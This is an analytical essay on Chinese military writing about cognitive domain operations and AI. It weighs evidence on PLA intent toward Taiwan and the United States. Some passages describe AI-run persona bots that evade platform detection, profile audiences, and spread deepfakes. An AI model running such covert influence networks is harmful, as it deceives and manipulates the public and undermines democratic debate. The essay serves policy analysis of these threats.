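# Chinese Military Writing on Cognitive Domain Operations and AI, and What It Shows About Intent

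## What cognitive domain operations are and what PLA writers want AI to do

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), use the term "cognitive domain operations" for efforts to influence how an adversary's leaders, soldiers and public perceive events, make decisions and behave, in peace and war. The PLA is the armed wing of the Chinese Communist Party, and its first duty is to keep the Party in power. Its researchers began writing about these operations around 2005. The concept became popular in the late 2010s, and by 2023 many of the articles discussed using artificial intelligence (AI) to study an audience, write messages for it and post them under invented names.

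These texts appear in Chinese in the PLA's daily newspaper, military journals and textbooks. Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga, an analyst at the American research organisation RAND, has done much of the translating and assessing of them for English readers. His *Cognitive Domain Operations* (2019) described the concept while its vocabulary was still unsettled, and several longer studies for RAND followed.

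### The mind as a domain of war

Armies usually divide war by where it happens, whether on land, at sea, in the air or, more recently, in space and cyberspace. A group of PLA researchers instead divides it into a physical domain of troops and weapons, an information domain of data and networks, and a cognitive domain of people's minds. An air-defence battery can be attacked in all three. Destroying its radar with a missile is a physical attack, and jamming the radar so that its screen fills with false tracks is an information attack. A cognitive attack succeeds if the commander comes to doubt the screen, the orders or the point of the war, and so holds fire even though the equipment works.

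Zeng Huafeng, a theorist at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology who helped popularise the idea, defined the cognitive domain in 2017 as "the area in which feelings, perception, understanding, beliefs, and values exist". The translation comes from *Chinese Next-Generation Psychological Warfare* (Beauchamp-Mustafaga, 2023), the fullest English account of the concept. Zeng included morale, cohesion, leadership and public opinion in this domain. PLA theorists treat control of each domain as a goal of war. They already wrote of dominance at sea, in the air and over information, so they coined "command of the mind" for the new domain.

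In *Exploring the Implications of Generative AI for Chinese Military Cyber-Enabled Influence Operations*, testimony to a US congressional commission, Beauchamp-Mustafaga (2024) reconstructs the military argument for targeting minds. PLA planners want to win by making the enemy's whole military system stop working, with as little destruction as possible. An enemy who gives up before being totally destroyed has made a decision, and decisions happen in the cognitive domain. An attack there aims directly at the decision to give up, which bombs and missiles bring about indirectly. As of early 2024, this was the position of one group of researchers and not yet doctrine, which is officially approved guidance on how to fight.

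### An update of the Three Warfares

The PLA ran influence operations long before its researchers began studying the cognitive domain. An influence operation is any organised effort, open or covert, to change what a target group believes or does. In the early and mid-2000s, the PLA developed a framework called the Three Warfares. Psychological warfare targets enemy decision-makers and troops. Public opinion warfare uses the media to sway the enemy population and audiences elsewhere. Legal warfare uses the law to justify China's actions and discredit the enemy's. When the PLA took its influence operations online, it mostly classed them as public opinion warfare.

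The Three Warfares framework dates from the stage the PLA calls informatized warfare, in which victory depends on networks and data. The next stage is intelligentized warfare, in which AI is central. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, has noted that China's 2019 defence white paper described modern war as moving in this direction. Beauchamp-Mustafaga reads cognitive domain operations as an attempt to carry the Three Warfares over from the first stage to the second. This is a reasonable inference by an outside analyst, but no authoritative PLA text (one whose author or approval process suggests it reflects official thinking) explains how cognitive domain operations and the Three Warfares fit together.

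How much of this is new is debatable, but the clearest change is in the technology. Zeng's ambitions are also larger than those of the older manuals. The tactics Zeng lists include cutting a population off from its historical memory, changing how its elites think and taking apart the symbols of its national identity. But the 2006 *Science of Campaigns*, a PLA textbook, had already extended the targets of psychological warfare beyond enemy troops to civilians, friendly countries and international organisations. In 2020 Guo Yunfei, then president of the PLA's Information Engineering University, described the war drums of ancient armies as the prototype of cognitive domain operations.

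PLA writers tend to argue that AI will make minds matter more in war, even as machines do more of the fighting. A 2019 article on political work in the PLA reasoned that unmanned platforms will take most of the losses, so destroying them will be a poor measure of who is winning, and both sides will instead target the enemy's commanders and military and civilian morale. Beauchamp-Mustafaga notes that it is unclear whether PLA writers believe human decisions are becoming more important or only that technology is making those decisions easier to influence.

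### Four things to do with a brain

PLA researchers often divide work in the cognitive domain into four categories, each with a slogan. Guo's 2020 *PLA Daily* article is the most prominent statement of this scheme.

"Reading the brain" means finding out what other people think, ideally from the brain itself. Guo pointed to scanners that can partly reconstruct what a person is looking at. The scanners need a willing subject who lies still, and the PLA literature does not address how anyone would use them on an enemy.

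"Controlling the brain" means influencing or even dictating enemy thought and behaviour from outside. Some of this is close to science fiction. Two researchers at a state defence-electronics group imagined "brain hackers" who would make enemy leaders order their own side to give up. More practical examples include non-lethal microwave and laser weapons similar to the US military's Active Denial System, which uses directed energy to drive people away.

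"Strengthening the brain" means trying to improve the attention, memory and stress tolerance of one's own soldiers. Electrical stimulation, or training that feeds their brain signals back to them, might do this. "Resembling the brain" means using ideas from the brain's design to build better computers.

Beauchamp-Mustafaga acknowledges that much of this may be hyperbole, and cannot tell whether the writers represent mainstream PLA thinking or are outliers competing for funding. Most published discussion of cognitive domain operations is about the more ordinary practice of using the internet, especially social media, to influence foreign opinion. This emphasis may also be misleading, because researchers who work on social media adopted the term early and publish where outsiders can read them.

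### Five objectives and five steps

From the PLA's writing on psychological warfare, Beauchamp-Mustafaga draws five objectives, which very likely carry over to cognitive domain operations:

- to degrade the decisions of enemy leaders;
- to weaken the will to fight, meaning the readiness of soldiers, leaders and the public to keep resisting;
- to undermine public support for a war;
- to undermine the enemy government from within;
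- to support deterrence.

The PLA has published no formal doctrine on how to pursue them. The closest thing is a 2016 book by Liao Dongsheng, a psychological warfare researcher, published by the press of the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's top military research institution. To measure whether psychological warfare works, Liao had to break it into stages, and he arrived at a loop of five steps that many Western specialists would find familiar.

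| Step | What happens | Technologies of main interest to PLA authors, in Beauchamp-Mustafaga's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collection | The sender gathers and analyses data on the target and its surroundings | Big data |
| 2. Content creation | The sender makes material to suit that target | Information processing, including faked sound and video |
| 3. Transmission | The material travels to the target | None; information processing and subliminal messaging play supporting roles |
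| 4. Internal processing | The target takes the material in and interprets it | Cognitive modelling, subliminal messaging |
| 5. Feedback | The sender compares the effect with the intention and starts again | Big data, brain imaging |

AI is clearly useful in the first and last steps of the loop, where it can make sense of more data than analysts could read, and in the second, where it can produce the material. The fourth step, influence, is harder because it happens inside the target's mind, and Zeng called it the least controlled link in the process. This is why PLA writers are interested in cognitive modelling, which would combine data on a person with brain science to predict that person's decisions. American analysts may think this is impossible, but Beauchamp-Mustafaga sees the danger in Chinese leaders believing that it works and entering a crisis sure that they can steer the other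 side.

### Li Bicheng's automated "public opinion guidance"

The most concrete plan for automating the loop comes from Li Bicheng, an information warfare researcher. Li spent most of his career at PLA institutions and is now a professor at Huaqiao University, which is civilian. In 2016 he published a design for a system of "online public opinion struggle" and called for better means of "online information deception" and "online public opinion guidance". "Public opinion guidance" is a Party term for steering what people think.

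Li developed the design further in a 2019 article with a co-author from Base 311, the only PLA operational unit publicly known to be dedicated to influence operations, with a historical focus on Taiwan. They complained that the output of the fake accounts then in use was "mechanized without regard for personality, occupation, and age differences", as translated in *The Rise of Generative AI and the Coming Era of Social Media Manipulation* (Marcellino, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues, 2023). Nothing in the posts suggested an individual, so platforms found and deleted them easily. The article proposed replacing sockpuppets, the false identities that people operate by hand, with software agents.

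The design gives these agents five functions, four of which correspond to Liao's steps. The agents receive orders from a command centre, along with a picture of current opinion produced by collection. They pick a text-generating model that fits the topic, style and emotional tone in the orders, and write posts in character, which is content creation. They publish in a pattern that suits the character, which is transmission. They change their timing and approach as opinion shifts, which is feedback. The fifth function is coordination among the agents, so that many accounts work toward the same goal. People still set the aims. Liao's fourth step has no counterpart in the design because the system has no access to the target's thoughts, and its only evidence is what people later say online.

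A 2020 article by Li and three co-authors drew this as a single chain from orders to posts, with a model that writes the text and a mechanism that decides when and how to deliver it. The writing was the weak point, because language models that could keep up a character in conversation were not available when Li described the need for them. As late as January 2023, Li was publishing on how to make an older model, a version of Google's BERT, put more convincing emotion into text. Marcellino and colleagues think that generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or sound on request, fills the gap almost exactly. In their view, it improves "the plausibility of the messenger rather than the message". Fake news was already easy to write, but the PLA lacked fake people whom others would take for real, and a way to run thousands of them without hiring thousands of staff.

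*Dr. Li Bicheng or How China Learned to Stop Worrying*, a 183-page RAND study by Smith, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues (2024), examines Li's career, including his funding, his move out of the PLA system in 2016 and the technical merits of his designs. It places these in a longer history of renewed zeal for online propaganda from 2013, early experiments on foreign social media in 2017 and 2018, and a "full embrace" from 2019.

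Published accounts differ on how important Li is. RAND's *The United States Isn't Ready for the New Age of AI-Fueled Disinformation* (2023), a commentary for general readers, called him "the ultimate insider" and his articles a harbinger of what was coming. The Washington Times (2024) described him as leading the Chinese military into adopting AI. RAND's newsletter was more cautious when it announced the long study, saying that Li "may be" the military's leading expert on generative AI and "may also be" an advocate of using it to run large networks of fake accounts. Li's professional ties are firmer evidence. He has a co-author from Base 311, continues to write with PLA researchers and still receives PLA money. People who run influence operations are therefore likely to know the design, but these ties do not establish that anyone built it.

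### What PLA authors wrote about generative AI in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but PLA writers seem to have paid it little attention until the following March, when they began publishing a series of articles about it. Most of the articles discuss how the United States might use the technology against China, but China could use the same methods against the United States, and some authors say so. ChinaTalk, a newsletter that translated PLA commentary from April 2023, found that the writers worried about the Western lead in generative AI and also hoped to use such tools to influence public opinion in wartime.

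The most common idea is a better social bot, an account run by software that poses as a person. In April 2023, researchers including a leading figure at an institute that supplies the PLA with command systems argued that bots built on ChatGPT could not only post but also answer other users and keep up long conversations. Once "instilled with personalities, positions and tendencies", they wrote, the bots would blend in and become tools for shaping opinion, harder to spot than earlier fake accounts run by people. Li had specified the same capabilities in 2019, and ChatGPT now seemed to provide them.

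Other authors focused more on the audience. Writing in *Military Digest* in June 2023, Chen Changxiao and three co-authors described "precision cognitive attacks", in which software would profile each user from data on their preferences, then produce and deliver messages to match. The article also discussed "information cocoons", closed circles where people meet only views they already hold. An attacker who creates or hardens these circles can weaken a society's shared values and split it into small groups. The authors acknowledged that before generative AI this was expensive, depended on topics that were already trending, and was easy to detect and defeat. They expected ChatGPT to make it cheaper, faster and more discreet.

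Chen's group also expected generative AI to make deepfakes, which are forged but realistic recordings of people, easier to use covertly in offensive operations. PLA interest in doctored material goes back to at least 2005, under the label "synthetic information", and a 2011 article proposed imitating the voices of enemy commanders to mislead their subordinates. A writer in the *PLA Daily* thought that forged text might work better than forged recordings, because a model that has learned one person's style can exchange messages as that person, and the recipient will not notice without deliberately checking.

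PLA authors also discussed how a popular chatbot could gradually shift its users' views, but almost entirely as a threat to China. Several feared that American models would spread Western values this way. Beauchamp-Mustafaga looked for a PLA text that proposed doing the same with a Chinese model and found none, but noted that models trained under Chinese censorship will lean toward the Party's line anyway.

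PLA writers were enthusiastic about the technology but also had reservations. Hu Xiaofeng, one of the PLA's best-known researchers, warned in March 2023 against both underestimating and overestimating it, and listed problems with training data, trust and transparency. Two other writers judged that its full military application was still "relatively far away". A May 2023 article observed that models invent facts and have trouble with puns, historical allusions and cultural symbols. The writers at the command-systems institute reported an estimate that Chinese companies were two to three years behind ChatGPT, with the military industry further behind.

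Some of this is out of date. Models now handle wordplay and allusion far better than they did in 2023, and the best Chinese open-weight models trail the leading American ones by some months. Even in 2023, a model that missed some puns may have been an improvement for the PLA, whose researchers regularly complain that it has too few people who know foreign languages and societies well. Better models do less to solve the political problem. When Chinese experts asked ChatGPT where COVID-19 came from, it answered "China", which a PLA officer would not want a Chinese system to post. Beauchamp-Mustafaga suggests that fear of trouble at home could keep Chinese agencies from using generative AI, or push them toward politically safe models that perform worse.

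### Three claims about "offensive aims"

PLA textbooks use the word "offensive" in a narrow sense. The *Science of Campaigns* divides psychological warfare into offensive operations, which work on the enemy's mind, and defensive operations, which protect one's own. An army needs both in any war, including one it did not start. So when a PLA author writes about offensive cognitive domain operations, the word "offensive" does not by itself indicate who would start the fighting.

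Analysts who find "offensive aims" in these writings may be making any of three claims. One is that the PLA studies how to influence foreign leaders, troops and publics. The articles are enough to prove this claim.

Another is that the PLA intends to use what it studies. Researchers' proposals bear on that, but so do orders, budgets and purchases, which researchers do not decide. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), for instance, draws on thousands of requests for proposal, the public notices in which the PLA describes what it wants and invites bids.

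The last claim is that China intends to start a war. A government would want to break Taiwanese will to fight and keep the United States out whether it planned to invade Taiwan or hoped to get its way without invading. Zeng, like many Chinese strategists, ranks victory without fighting as the highest form of war.

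## The case that the writings show offensive aims

Much of what PLA researchers write about cognitive domain operations is abstract enough to apply to any adversary. The case for offensive aims rests on a smaller group of texts, mostly about Taiwan, in which the researchers name a target or describe it closely enough for outsiders to identify it.

### Base 311 and Taiwanese social media

Base 311, the PLA's influence operations unit, was studying Taiwanese social media well before it began using the term "cognitive domain." *Exploring Chinese Military Thinking on Social Media Manipulation Against Taiwan* (Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Drun, 2021) traces this interest through articles by staff of the Huayi Broadcasting Company, which presents itself as a commercial broadcaster but is probably part of the base. In 2011 a Huayi editor surveyed the microblogs that Taiwanese people used and recommended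 working through "opinion leaders" to change the direction of debate when necessary. In 2015 Base 311 personnel studied Ko Wen-je's successful campaign for mayor of Taipei, which had used social media data to adjust its messages.

The tone hardened after January 2016, when the Democratic Progressive Party, which Beijing regards as separatist, won Taiwan's national election. Huayi staff writing that year called for more "awareness of online public opinion intervention". They wanted mainland scholars to join Taiwanese online media, argue with users there and guide opinion "toward a direction favorable to us".

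In 2017 Lai Dongwei, a graduate student at the PLA's Nanjing Political Institute, published a guide to sounding local on PTT, a Taiwanese bulletin board similar to Reddit. Users there mix Mandarin with Southern Min, the island's other main language. Lai warned that a single sentence in a northern mainland style would stand out and create "an invisible wall", and explained how to change vocabulary and sentence structure to give a post "Taiwanese flavor". Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Drun infer that by 2017 the goal of manipulating Taiwanese social media was so widespread in the PLA that even a graduate student could contribute. One student's article is weak support for that conclusion, especially as Lai probably grew up speaking Southern Min. But someone who only wanted to understand PTT would not need to pass as Taiwanese on it, so the article is good evidence that people in the PLA studied covert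 influence on Taiwan, though it does little to show that any unit followed the advice.

An October 2018 article on equipment for cognitive domain operations is stronger evidence, because some of its authors worked for Base 311, the unit that would use the equipment. They and their co-authors from the National University of Defense Technology were researchers and computer engineers. They complained that the PLA had done "little research" on tools for mainstream social networks, and named Facebook, Twitter and LINE, a messaging app popular in Taiwan. China blocks all three at home, so such tools would be useful mainly against audiences outside the mainland. The article called for software to synthesise voices, track users' mood and release propaganda in real time. It also suggested buying or leasing existing channels while "ensuring secrecy". It is unclear whose channels these would be, but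 Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Drun think they could belong to propaganda offices in Fujian, the province facing Taiwan, or to Taiwanese companies and media, some of which might not know whom they were helping.

Beauchamp-Mustafaga pointed out that the article was drafted in May 2018 and published a month before Taiwan's local elections in November. He thinks it probably reflected preparations to interfere in them. The dates are consistent with this, but engineers who were still asking for basic research in May would have had only six months to build anything. The article cannot show whether the PLA did interfere that year.

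The 2018 article supports the second of the three claims about intent, that the PLA intends to use what it studies, because members of an operational unit were specifying tools for their own work on named foreign platforms. It does not support the claim that China intends to start a war, since a government that hoped to get its way through Taiwan's voters, without fighting, would want the same tools.

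### A plan for taking a city

The most detailed text, a March 2025 article in *Military Art*, is much more recent and is plainly about war. *Military Art* is the PLA's leading internal journal of military theory. The Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, oversees the journal and restricts it to military readers. The article proposes "all-domain megacity incapacitation warfare". *Total War on Taipei* (Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga, 2026) describes it for English readers.

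In older PLA usage, "incapacitation warfare" meant disabling enemy troops without killing them, for example with sound or lasers. The *Military Art* article extends the idea to a whole city. The aim is to cut the city off from help, stop it from supporting military operations, break up the system that runs its defence, destroy its people's cohesion and prevent recovery. According to the article, the method requires neither "total occupation of the city" nor the destruction of the enemy's army. The city is meant to surrender while much of it, and many of its defenders, are still intact.

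Chinese forces would pursue this along three lines of effort, beginning with a blockade. They would stop supplies from entering the city and attack aid on the way. They would also cut the flow of information by striking command centres and communication hubs, and by using jamming, cyberattacks and AI deepfakes against military information systems, news networks and social media. According to *Chinese Military Thinking on Siege Warfare*, the PLA has since 2017 treated the siege of a major city as a distinct type of campaign, with its own doctrinal guidance.

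Alongside the blockade, precision strikes would destroy the city's ability to support a defence. Drones and special forces would target commanders, key facilities and the people who operate critical equipment. Special forces would also take over power grids and maintenance depots, by force or bribery, for Chinese troops to use after landing. Other targets include runways, electrical substations, sewage treatment plants and backup systems. The authors advise against hitting power plants, reservoirs and air traffic control towers, which would be hard to rebuild after the war. Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga remark that the plan is meant to limit the burden on Beijing and seems to give much less weight to the harm to Taiwan.

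The remaining line of effort is cognitive attack. Chinese propaganda would try to convince residents that Beijing's cause is just and that their own leaders are guilty of wrongdoing. The authors want to build separate "information bubbles and echo chambers" for soldiers and civilians. Algorithms would decide what each audience sees, and some of the content would be deepfakes. The authors also mention "information munitions" hidden in videos and images on platforms such as Meta and TikTok, a phrase that recalls the subliminal messages PLA researchers have proposed for years. They expect these attacks to weaken the will to resist and end the fighting quickly, and call them the "optimal means" of taking the city.

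PLA authors had discussed most of these techniques before, including in the 2023 articles on generative AI, but only as general possibilities. The *Military Art* article places them in a campaign, alongside missile strikes and a landing. Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga regard this as the main advance. PLA theory previously aimed to paralyse the enemy's flow of information so that its forces could no longer operate. In the new concept, the blockade and strikes are meant mainly to make the enemy decide to surrender.

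Residents cannot watch a deepfake if their phones have no signal. Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga describe the goal as complete control of information from the start of the war. That would presumably mean shutting down the city's own channels while keeping open those that carry China's messages, and it is not clear how Chinese forces would do both on platforms owned by American companies.

The authors never name the city. Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga infer that it is Taipei from two passages. In one, the authors write of conducting operations while "guarding against intervention by the strong enemy", the PLA's usual term for the United States. In the other, they claim that China has "facts, legal legitimacy, and emotional resonance" on its side in taking control of the city. It is hard to think of another large city that China claims and that American forces might defend. The references to a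 landing and to facilities that China will want afterwards also fit Taipei.

The South China Morning Post's *Systems collapse could knock out Taiwan without fight, military magazine says* describes a magazine article on "urban collapse warfare" whose author writes more openly and names Taiwan. The author estimates that an attacker could cut electricity and water for days, stopping traffic and causing food shortages, and calls this a "low-cost, high-efficiency military option for resolving the Taiwan issue". The attack would mainly target infrastructure, but it too is meant to destroy the will to resist.

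### Why a proposal might matter

Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga acknowledge that the *Military Art* concept is not doctrine, but they think it would be a mistake to dismiss it as the work of an ambitious researcher. One reason is that the journal's restricted circulation lets authors be specific and blunt about plans for Taiwan.

The officers' positions also suggest offensive aims. Senior Colonel Cheng Jinming leads a research institute within the Academy of Military Science and published a textbook on combined offensive operations in 2013. Lieutenant Colonel Li Hengrui is a researcher at the same academy. Lieutenant Colonel Wang Haiyuan teaches at the command college of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force that helps control the population inside China. Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga note that the police could play the same role in Taiwan, which might explain why one of their instructors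 helped write a plan for capturing a city.

They also argue that the concept follows from China's top-level strategy, which officials call "national total war". The Chinese term refers to mobilising the whole country, so that institutions such as the media and the financial system support the armed forces in a conflict, whereas "total war" in English usually means a war without moral or political limits. Leaders of the Academy of Military Science have written that this mobilisation is already part of national and military strategy. *Military Art* applies it by making civilians responsible for delivering the cognitive effects, under a national body that would coordinate them with the military.

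The war in Ukraine reinforced this thinking. PLA analysts believe the United States coordinated its public messages, intelligence releases and cyber operations to help Ukraine. They treat early American predictions of a short war as a "cognitive smoke bomb" meant to make Russia underestimate its opponent. A simpler explanation is that American officials expected Ukraine to lose quickly and were wrong. Either way, analysts who believe a few public statements can help defeat an army have good reason to want the same ability.

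Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga would look for two signs that the wider PLA is adopting the concept: its inclusion in exercises focused on Taiwan, and continued investment in the cognitive warfare capabilities described. China has not yet shown the national coordination that the plan requires, although the five-year plan it issued in early 2026 prioritizes the underlying capabilities.

The article is stronger evidence of intended use than anything from 2017 or 2018, because senior researchers chose a recognisable target, assigned tasks to forces and explained how persuasion and firepower would work together. Still, the intention is the researchers' own, and it becomes the PLA's only if commanders adopt it. The article is less direct evidence that China means to start a war. A blockade followed by a landing is offensive in the ordinary sense, not merely in the textbook sense of working on an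 enemy's mind. But the article explains how to take the city if the Party gives the order, and it gives no sign of whether or when the Party will do so.

### Total war against the United States

The same strategy applies to the United States. In the journal *China Military Science*, researchers wrote that victory over the United States requires "accumulating the advantages of total war". They said a coordinated national system could use cognitive effects, among other tools, to "fracture the hegemonic system" and so relieve pressure on China's "primary theater of operations". In other words, China would try to split the United States from its allies, or Americans from one another, so that fewer forces reached the main battle. Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga, who translated the passage, take it as a sign that Chinese planners are already considering how such a war would unfold.

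This is direct evidence that PLA researchers want to use influence against the United States in a war. According to the Pentagon's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025), China's top military strategy focuses squarely on overcoming the United States through national total war. The phrase "total war" refers to the mobilisation and does not necessarily mean that the aims would be total too. The Pentagon judges that the PLA probably wants the political goals of any war, even a total war, to stay limited and clearly defined.

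### Sorting American politicians

A 2021 study deals with the United States in peacetime. The researchers came from the National University of Defense Technology and the Strategic Support Force, the branch that handled space, cyber and information warfare until the PLA dissolved it in 2024. They collected Twitter posts by 21 prominent American politicians, including senior officials in the first Trump administration, and used them to train several deep learning models. They then used the models to predict the views of 20 sitting senators and governors and to sort these politicians into four political factions. A version of BERT, the model that Li Bicheng also used, did best. The researchers also asked intelligence analysts to check the results for individual politicians.

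The work's stated purpose was to help intelligence analysts assess "U.S. political inclinations" and the future of relations with China. But Beauchamp-Mustafaga told Congress's US-China commission in 2024 that he thought it was meant to find politicians who might be favourable to China, so that China could support them and oppose the others. He called it the first public evidence of how Chinese agencies could use social media to choose candidates for election interference.

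He cited American intelligence on the 2022 midterm elections as support. The National Intelligence Council concluded that China had tacitly approved efforts to influence a handful of races involving members of both parties. It also judged that Chinese officials probably saw some of this activity as consistent with standing guidance to counter politicians viewed as anti-China and support those viewed as pro-China. Anyone following that guidance needs a list of which politicians fall into each group, and the PLA study describes a method for compiling such a list.

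But embassies everywhere track which politicians are friendly, and this is useful even without any plan to interfere in elections. An analyst can learn what a well-known senator thinks of China without a neural network, so an automated method would be more valuable for the thousands of lesser-known politicians whom no analyst has time to read. Beauchamp-Mustafaga's inference is somewhat more plausible for this group, because the researchers said they had also analysed 75 members of Congress and 39 governors, and American intelligence reported in 2023 that Beijing was redoubling its efforts at the state and local level.

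On its own, the study proves only that PLA researchers have examined how to classify American politicians. The intelligence findings make it more likely that China intends to use such work, though no public evidence connects this model to any election. The study is not evidence for or against plans for war.

### The Pentagon's assessment and a stronger one

In its 2023 China report, which Beauchamp-Mustafaga quoted in the same testimony, the Pentagon went further than the individual texts and gave two likely purposes for the PLA's cognitive domain operations. The PLA would use them to keep the United States or others out of a war, or would use them offensively, to influence how a society sees events or to "polarize" it. Unlike deterring outsiders, which only makes sense if there is a conflict for them to enter, polarising a society can begin at any time. In 2024 the Pentagon added the aim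 of frightening an opponent into surrender, which is close to what the *Military Art* paper proposed the following year.

The Pentagon's 2025 report describes the aims of China's overseas influence operations in diplomatic terms, as forestalling what Beijing sees as American attempts to contain it through alliances and persuading America's security partners to move closer to China. It says Beijing directs the PLA, the intelligence services, the foreign ministry and state media to discredit critics abroad and shape foreign opinion. This amounts to an official American judgement that the PLA means to use what it studies. The report also finds that China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027, but the Pentagon bases that judgement about readiness on the PLA's modernisation goals, not on its writing about the cognitive domain.

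Kerry Gershaneck takes the strongest view in *Taiwan's Multidomain Cognitive War* (2026), published by the US Marine Corps University Press. Gershaneck argues that the Chinese Communist Party is already fighting "a world war to achieve its goal of global hegemony", largely in people's minds, and that its immediate objective is to annex Taiwan. In this account, the Party hopes to use "brain control" to make the Taiwanese give up without a fight and even welcome the invaders. Gershaneck rejects the objection that every country tries to influence others, arguing that the Party's repression at home shows what it would do with control over minds abroad.

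The phrase "brain control" comes from a June 2020 article in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal. The article may be a version of one that Guo Yunfei published in the *PLA Daily* that month, since both trace the practice to ancient war drums. If so, Gershaneck is presenting the opinion of Guo, a military university president, as the Party's settled view.

Gershaneck's definition of cognitive warfare is also very broad, covering propaganda, bribery, lawsuits, election interference, military intimidation and weapons that affect the brain. If all of these count as war, China has already started one, and the claim that it intends to do so is true by definition. Gershaneck makes a more limited claim about war in the ordinary sense, which is that the Party is preparing an invasion but would prefer to take Taiwan without "bloody and costly kinetic combat". Gershaneck also reports, citing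 the Taiwan analyst J. Michael Cole, that Beijing has largely given up trying to win over the Taiwanese public and now concentrates on weakening the island's democratic institutions, isolating it abroad and drawing away its skilled workers.

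## The case for a more cautious reading

A sceptic can accept every translation quoted so far and still think analysts have read too much into them. The writings may reflect fear of the United States more than ambition, and the people who wrote them may have little say over what the PLA does. Researchers who set out to study offensive ideas were bound to find some, but most PLA writing about AI concerns other uses.

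### A concept born of fear

The idea of the mind as a domain of war came to China from the United States. Beauchamp-Mustafaga pointed out in 2019 that a 2001 Defense Department report to Congress placed a cognitive domain beside the physical and information domains. In 2006, an American joint manual on information operations called the cognitive dimension the most important of the three. Among the factors that matter there, it listed leadership, morale, unit cohesion, training, experience, situational awareness and public opinion. Zeng Huafeng's 2017 description of the domain has the same seven items in the same order.

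The first PLA articles on the subject, in 2005, dealt mainly with how decision-makers think in wartime. Many early writings seem to have drawn on a single Chinese book about American operational theory, and they did not treat the internet as the main way to influence an enemy's thinking.

The mood changed after the 2009 protests in Iran and the Arab Spring, in which protesters organised through social media. Chinese leaders already blamed Washington for the "color revolutions", the mass protests that had brought down governments in several former Soviet republics. From 2013 to 2016, PLA research on the cognitive domain was mostly about the danger of the same thing happening in China. Zeng and a colleague, Shi Haiming, called in 2013 for "national cognitive security". In a book the next year, they attributed the Soviet collapse to a "quiet war" that the United States had planned and launched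 against Soviet minds. A 2015 textbook from the PLA's National Defense University accused unnamed countries of using Twitter and Facebook to incite unrest abroad.

PLA researchers soon saw that they could use these methods too. By 2016, a writer in *China Military Science* had extended the concept to enemy populations in peacetime. Zeng's own proposals drew on what American psychological operations had supposedly done to the Soviet Union. On this account, the PLA was copying an attack it believed the United States had already carried out.

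Beijing's official position is that China is the victim of such operations. In October 2023, Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in other countries' affairs. Two years later, Xiamen police offered rewards for information about 18 people they accused of waging psychological warfare for Taiwan's military. PLA writers make similar charges against Washington. One claimed in July 2023 that the US government was working on an "influence machine" to subvert other countries from inside. In its 2023 China report, the Pentagon acknowledged that Beijing considers its own influence operations defensive when they counter what it perceives as subversion.

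Beauchamp-Mustafaga told the US-China commission in 2024 that the fear was hard to overstate. But he noted that PLA authors routinely write about threats, and argued that this "should not be exculpatory". A 2022 article in a PLA journal supports his point, because it proposed an attack on defensive grounds. The article complained that Western countries were smearing China, and concluded that China must "have the courage to use social bots" to bombard the enemy's social networks until it drowned them out.

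Chinese military writing also did not move neatly from alarm to offence. Zeng listed his tactics for winning control of minds in a 2014 interview, when the alarm was at its height. In 2023 Beauchamp-Mustafaga still could not tell whether some PLA discussions of strategic psychological warfare only described what the writers thought Americans were doing or set out a road map for China.

Fear therefore helps to explain why the PLA became interested in cognitive domain operations, but it is poor evidence that the PLA will hold back. A public pledge such as the 2023 initiative is also weak evidence about covert operations, whichever government makes it. Fear is better evidence against the claim that China intends to start a war, because a government worried about its own survival can build these tools without planning to invade anyone.

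### How much the authors count

Analysts rank PLA texts by how authoritative they are. For his 2023 report, Beauchamp-Mustafaga judged each source by its author's institution and record on the subject, where it was published, and any government funding. For theory, he relied most on the *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from the Academy of Military Science, and on two PLA teaching texts. For technology, he used journal articles by researchers at military universities. He set aside a 2020 article on AI and psychological warfare because its author taught humanities at Beijing Forestry University, had no record in the field and had published outside the military press.

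The bold proposals come from journal articles and newspaper essays, while the most authoritative texts contain little about the cognitive domain. The 2006 *Science of Campaigns* mentions it once. The PLA's 2011 dictionary of military terms refers to it but does not count it among the five main domains of war. In 2020 the National Defense University listed it among the domains that joint operations must coordinate, but left it out of a separate list of new domains that included the deep sea and the polar regions.

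Beauchamp-Mustafaga writes that none of his sources is "singularly authoritative", though together they show the broad contours of Chinese military thinking. He is also concerned that the most ambitious authors may be outliers competing for resources. This is plausible, because Xi has made AI a military priority, which gives a psychological warfare specialist who wants funding good reason to promise a breakthrough using AI.

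The number of articles can also mislead. Beauchamp-Mustafaga found that Chen Changxiao, whose group described "precision cognitive attacks" in June 2023, published the same text in another journal a month later. The April 2023 article on ChatGPT-based bots is a similar case, because its lead author also reused his own work. A reader who counted these as four articles by independent thinkers would overestimate how widely the ideas had spread.

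Low-ranking texts can still be useful evidence. The dictionary was published before the term "cognitive domain operations" became popular, so the term's absence is weak evidence of what the PLA thinks now. Outsiders may also be unable to get the more specific texts. A 2019 National Defense University book on new technology for psychological warfare is marked for internal use, and the *Military Art* article on taking a city appeared in a restricted journal.

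Rank also matters less when the writers would do the work themselves. The engineers from Base 311 who asked for tools for Facebook and LINE knew what their unit did without a strategy textbook. Doubts about the writers' authority therefore weaken any claim that the PLA as a whole has adopted a plan, but they give much less reason to think that its influence specialists do not mean what they write.

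### What the same method would find in Washington

The 2023 RAND report was designed to study threats. The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which studied long-term military competition, paid for it. Beauchamp-Mustafaga examined offensive uses of psychological warfare and left out how the PLA protects its own troops and public, although he notes that the PLA spends significant time and resources on this. He also did not systematically compare Chinese thinking with American thinking or test whether the technologies would work.

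These were reasonable limits for one project, and he states them plainly. But readers who forget that they are seeing only the offensive half of Chinese thinking, with no American thinking for comparison, may mistake ordinary military interest in influence for a sign of unusual aggression.

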